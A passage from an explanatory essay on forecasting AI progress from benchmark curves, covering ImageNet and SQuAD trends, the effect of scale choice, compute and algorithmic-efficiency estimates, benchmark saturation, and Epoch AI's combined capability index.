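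Researchers can avoid most of this by asking the model to copy the shortest phrase that answers the question, showing it a few examples, and treating replies such as "not stated" as abstentions. They can also have a person or a second model judge whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Each choice changes the score, and scores from a lenient judge can't be compared with those in Stanford's ranking. Even with a good prompt, the model has not been fine-tuned on SQuAD's training questions, as the specialised systems were.

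From 2012 until about 2020, nearly every serious entrant trained on the same labelled examples for the same task, so a higher score usually meant a better method. Leading laboratories no longer prepare their main models for either test, so a low score may now mean only that a model has not learned the test's conventions. Hardt proposes fine-tuning models on a benchmark's training data before testing them. Doing this for GPT-5.4 and its rivals with ImageNet's training images would make the comparison fair again. Until someone does, the lack of new ImageNet records since 2023 is poor evidence that image recognition has stopped improving.

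## Whether the curves can predict later progress

Extending a benchmark curve can predict scores two or three years ahead, provided the test is far from its ceiling and no new kind of system appears. In 2014, a line through the ImageNet results on a suitable scale would have come close to the winning errors of 2016 and 2017. The same method would have failed badly in 2011, a year before AlexNet, and on SQuAD 2.0 in 2019. Neither curve was much use for predicting the general-purpose language models that came later.

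### How much depends on the scale

Russakovsky and colleagues give a winning top-5 error on ImageNet of 28.2% for 2010 and 6.7% for 2014, an average fall of 5.4 points a year. A straight line through these two results reaches zero around the start of 2016 and predicts negative error rates after that. It also treats a fall from 28% to 27% as equal to a fall from 2% to 1%, although the second halves the number of mistakes.

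A common alternative is the log-odds scale, which Kornblith and colleagues used to compare accuracies. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. The 2010 winner had 2.5 right answers per wrong one and the 2014 winner had 13.9, so the log-odds rose from 0.93 to 2.63, or about 0.425 a year. At that rate, they would reach 3.48 in 2016, which means 32.6 right answers per wrong one, or an error of 3.0%. The table shows the predictions from four scales if progress on each continues at its average rate from 2010 to 2014.

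| Quantity that changes by a fixed amount each year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.3% | below zero | below zero |
| Log-odds | 4.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Logarithm of the error | 4.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 / error | 5.6% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| *Actual winning error* | *3.57%* | *about 3.0%* | *2.25%* |

The log-odds line predicts the later results well, but anyone who picks that scale today already knows those results. The main reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on the outcome is that it can never predict an impossible error rate. This is also true of the reciprocal scale, which predicts almost twice the actual error for 2017. The results up to 2014 could not have shown which scale to use, because progress was uneven on all four, with yearly gains in log-odds ranging from 0.12 to 0.61.

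The choice of years matters just as much. A log-odds line through the contests of 2010 and 2011 gives an error of 14% for 2017 and doesn't reach 2.25% until about 2033. The line from 2010 to 2014, if extended far enough, gives errors that are too low. It gives 0.6% for the end of 2020, but Meta Pseudo Labels, the record system of January 2021, had a top-5 error of 1.2% on a validation set with many wrong labels.

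On SQuAD 2.0, extrapolating early progress gives forecasts that are too high on both of the obvious scales, linear and log-odds. The best F1 rose from 66.3 in May 2018 to 89.5 in March 2019. A straight line through those scores reaches 100 in August 2019. A log-odds line gives 99.8 for June 2021, when the leading entry scored 93.2. The log-odds scale allows for a ceiling of 100, but faulty questions probably put SQuAD 2.0's real ceiling several points lower, and nobody could have discovered that in advance by transforming the scores.

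### How large a jump AlexNet was

The choice of scale also affects how surprising a past result looks. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates how many years of earlier progress AlexNet delivered. The winning error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the old rate, so the result came about three years early. The same calculation puts it four years early using the logarithm of the error and six years early using the reciprocal.

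AI Impacts considers the last two scales more plausible than raw error. AlexNet doesn't count as a jump of more than ten years on any of the scales, which is the group's threshold for large discontinuities. This may seem low to people who remember 2012 as a turning point, because most of what changed was the methods other teams used afterwards, which one year's error rate doesn't measure.

The estimate has a more basic weakness because the old rate comes from only two contests, and the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes between the first and the second. AI Impacts acknowledges this weakness, calling the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet would have been worth more than six years of progress on the raw scale, compared with about a year and a half if the error had been one point lower.

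Sudden jumps are common on benchmarks. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers with Code. They used a neural network to sort 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. About 43% of the curves rose fairly steadily, and 35% came close to their final level early and then hardly moved. The other 22% stayed almost flat for a long time and then rose sharply. Anyone extending one of these curves during its flat stretch would have predicted almost no progress.

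Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth, and its top-1 record fits that description until about 2021. They could classify only benchmarks with at least five record results spread over a year or more. About half of all benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, too few to form a curve that could be extended.

### What produced the gains on ImageNet

A forecast might be more accurate if it predicted the causes of progress instead of the scores. On ImageNet, the most likely causes are better methods, more computing power ("compute") and more training images.

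In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known networks and recorded how much compute each needed to reach a fixed score, AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of about 79%. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a halving about every 16 months. Chips doubling in power every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

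Part of the 44-fold reduction in training compute arises because AlexNet went through the training images 90 times but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. Counting only those 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown get a 30-fold reduction and a halving time of about 17 months. By either count, better methods were a large part of the progress. But the measure covers only the compute needed to repeat an old result, and forecasters usually want to know about new results.

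Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a formula to the published scores and estimated training costs of 124 image classifiers. Leaving out random noise, it gives a system's top-1 accuracy as

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or images can limit accuracy on its own. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%, a little below its real score. From there, ten times the compute adds 5.8 points, ten times the images adds 1.2, and a year of better methods adds 2.9.

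By this estimate, better methods halve the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval is wide enough to include Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Better methods mostly reduced the compute needed, and their effect on how many images a system needs was too small to distinguish from zero.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much each of the three causes contributed to the gain from one system to another. Each cause's share depends on the order in which one changes the causes, so they averaged it over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. ViT-e is a very large Vision Transformer.

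| From | To | Better methods | More compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

In the competition years, most of the gain in ImageNet scores came from better methods. Later, compute and images from outside ImageNet together contributed about two thirds of the gain. Anyone who made a forecast in 2015 by extending the curve would therefore have implicitly assumed that laboratories would spend more to make up for slower gains in methods.

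The choice of target accuracy can change the apparent pace of improvement in methods tenfold. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, compared with 5.4 months for 84% and less than one month for 88%. With the methods of 2012 and only ImageNet's own images, σ(D) in the model's formula is 0.856, so no amount of compute could lift accuracy above 86%. Any system that reaches 88% therefore seems to owe almost everything to better methods or more data. A statement such as "algorithms double in efficiency every nine months" is incomplete unless it specifies the target accuracy.

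Few papers report how much compute their systems used, so the two researchers estimated it from each network's design or training time. They also assumed that methods improved at a constant rate, and they warn that their data are too poor to show whether the rate changed. The formula is useful for explaining past progress, but it can't predict whether progress will be faster or slower over the next five years.

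### A projection from 2020

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) explicitly forecast progress on both benchmarks. They examined 1,058 papers to see how performance had depended on compute. AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors for less than a week. Seven years later, Noisy Student used about a thousand of Google's AI chips for six days. Thompson and colleagues argued that compute use could not keep growing like this for long.

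"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" says that, in theory, the compute needed should grow at least with the fourth power of performance. If performance means one divided by the error rate, halving the error takes at least 2⁴, or 16, times the compute. For ImageNet, the paper estimates a power of nine, so halving the error takes about 500 times the compute. The 95% interval for that power runs from 7 to nearly 14, which corresponds to between 128 and about 15,000 times the compute. For SQuAD 1.1, the estimated power is 7.7, so halving the error takes about 200 times the compute.

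The researchers then projected what further gains would cost on 2020 hardware. A power law and an exponential curve fitted the past data about equally well, so they reported both. For SQuAD, error is 100 minus the F1 score.

| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Target error | Cost, power law | Cost, exponential curve | Lowest error since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | 11.5% | 5% | $100 billion | $10¹⁹ | 8.9% (7.6% with OmniVec) |
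| ImageNet, top-1 | 11.5% | 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² | as above |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 2% | $10 million | $10¹⁵ | 4.3% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 1% | $10 billion | $10³² | as above |

The two cost columns also depend on scale. For an error of 5% on ImageNet, curves that fit the same data equally well predict costs that differ by a factor of a hundred million.

Nobody has met these targets, as Thompson and colleagues expected, but that isn't good evidence for their explanation. Under the power law, reaching 2% error on SQuAD would have cost only $10 million, which large companies could easily afford, yet the record stopped at 4.3%. On ImageNet, about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, so even a system that made no mistakes would have to reproduce nearly 60% of the labellers' errors to reach a measured error of 5%. Faulty answer keys and fading interest would have stopped progress on both benchmarks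 even if compute had been free.

A fairer test would use the gains that did happen. The power law behind the table implies that the ImageNet record of 91.1% in February 2023 should have taken about 30 times as much compute as the best system of 2020. Checking this would require knowing the total compute used to train the record systems, including the pretrained networks their developers started from.

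The projection in the table also leaves out better methods, which Thompson and colleagues estimated separately. In their data, three years of better methods helped about as much as ten times the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves around every 11 months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine. The 100,000-fold saving that Thompson and colleagues thought an error of 5% required would then take 15 years. They doubted that their estimate applied to the best systems. They were right that progress would need much more efficient methods, but when they warned that compute would soon hold back a range of applications, they underestimated how much efficiency and spending could both rise.

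### Why a single test gives only a short forecast

A test can measure progress only while scores are between its floor and its ceiling, and much of that period may be over by the time there are enough scores to extrapolate from. Going from 10% to 90% correct is an increase of 4.4 in log-odds. At the average pace of the ImageNet winners from 2010 to 2014, that takes about ten years. At the pace of the SQuAD 2.0 record in its first ten months, it takes two and a half years, and SQuAD 2.0 scores had less room to rise than that because a program that always abstains already scores 48.9.

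Newer tests can saturate even faster. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate within months. It also reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measured how widespread saturation is among 60 language benchmarks. For each one, it divides the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If R is the result,

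saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top models' scores are too similar to tell apart. It was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 43% of those released in the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks had hidden questions. Among benchmarks of similar age, those put together by experts were less saturated than the others, which is a point against relying on crowd workers, as SQuAD did.

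The figure of 29 depends on the study's unusual choice to use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. For a test of that size, this raises the standard error of a 90% score from 0.3 points to 3. With the actual number of questions, the benchmarks rank in much the same order, but only 18% stay in the same one of the study's five categories. The study also found that larger tests were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean less uncertainty, but test designers still have good reason to make tests larger.

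### Joining many tests into one scale

One way around short-lived tests is to link them, so that a new test takes over where an old one reaches its ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This approach is close to item response theory, which Rodriguez and colleagues applied to SQuAD's questions, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

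As an invented example of the linking, let α be 1 for an easy test and a hard test, and let the easy test have difficulty 0. Model A scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 4. Model B is run only on the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is 4. An old model that was run only on the easy test and scored 27% has a capability of −1. B is therefore five units ahead of the old model. They have no test in common, so this comparison depends on model A's scores on both tests.

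Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because such models link the benchmarks too weakly. ImageNet results would be hard to add for the same reason. AlexNet and most of its successors can only classify images, so they have no scores on language or mathematics tests to link them to today's models.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The trend is a straight line, and the formula did not force this, because it contains no information about time. The scale that Ho and colleagues built from log-odds solves the problem of short-lived tests, but the shape of the trend still depends on the choice of scale. If the upper end were stretched, the same models would show accelerating progress, and every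 test score would still fit.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of about 6 a year, much faster than the estimates of 1.7 to 2.5 for ImageNet. However, their range for language models runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How well the joined scale has predicted

Ho and colleagues checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024 for the following year, and the predictions were somewhat too low. They chose that date as a worst case because that month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.

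Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The best models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models have gained about 14. Extending the trend for models without reasoning to June 2026 gives about 144 points, but the best model that month, Claude Fable 5, had 162. The error of more than 18 points is nearly as large as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

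Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each shape to the data up to some date, measured how well it predicted the following months, and then moved the date forward. This is a better procedure than choosing a scale for ImageNet in hindsight, because it tests each curve on results that were not used to fit it.

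Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI found no sign of a speed-up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools.

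Attempts to detect the next change of pace are likely to produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested a method of detecting accelerations on artificial data they generated. The method detected a doubling of pace within two or three months under realistic conditions, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none.

A later score allows a small test of Epoch AI's current line. The line's last data point is a record from 9 June 2026, which no model had beaten by the beginning of September, when the line had risen to 165. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, has 166 points. This is inside the line's 90% interval for every date in September and October. The check is approximate because adding new scores shifts the whole scale slightly, and it is easy to pass because the interval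 is about nine points wide. For the end of 2026, the line predicts 170, with an interval from 166 to 176.

### What a single number leaves out

An overall score averages different abilities. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra has 170 points in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. They cite a separate analysis in which two factors, general capability and this typical Claude profile, account for most of the variation in benchmark scores.

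Researchers still disagree about whether one number is enough to predict benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares a single index with several factors as predictors, and reports that tests of structure and tests of prediction give conflicting results for economic benchmarks.

A high position on the scale also does not mean that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The joined scale thus has the same weakness as ImageNet and SQuAD scores. It can predict later scores on similar tests fairly well for a year or so, but judging what a given number of points means in practice requires other evidence.

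### Whether the curves gave warning of large language models

The slope of the SQuAD curve gave little indication of later progress in language, and its last part was misleading. Between May 2019 and July 2021, the best F1 on SQuAD 1.1 rose by only 0.6 points. The curve therefore suggested that progress in language had nearly stopped, less than two years before OpenAI released GPT-4. The ImageNet curve was even less useful for predicting progress in language, since it measures image classification.

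Some observers noticed at the time that the curves had flattened because of the tests. According to Ott and colleagues, the AI Index of 2021 reported that gains in computer vision were flattening, while language models were outpacing the available tests of question answering and language understanding. This was right about SQuAD, but it did not forecast what the models would do next. Ott and colleagues' map of language benchmarks shows unusually large gains on many tasks at once around 2018 and 2019, which was a better sign of a general advance than any single curve.

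SQuAD's largest late gains, those of ELMo and BERT, came from pretraining on other text, and this was the record's best clue to later progress. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have predicted from these results that training on ordinary text would help with many other language tasks. But SQuAD could not provide the evidence needed to predict that larger models of this kind would hold conversations and write programs, because its answers were only phrases from a paragraph.

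Thompson and colleagues included question answering in their 2020 projection and expected rising costs to force the field towards other approaches. The occupational estimates by Felten, Raj and Seamans also missed language models, but because conversation and computer programming had too few past benchmark results to get a slope above zero.
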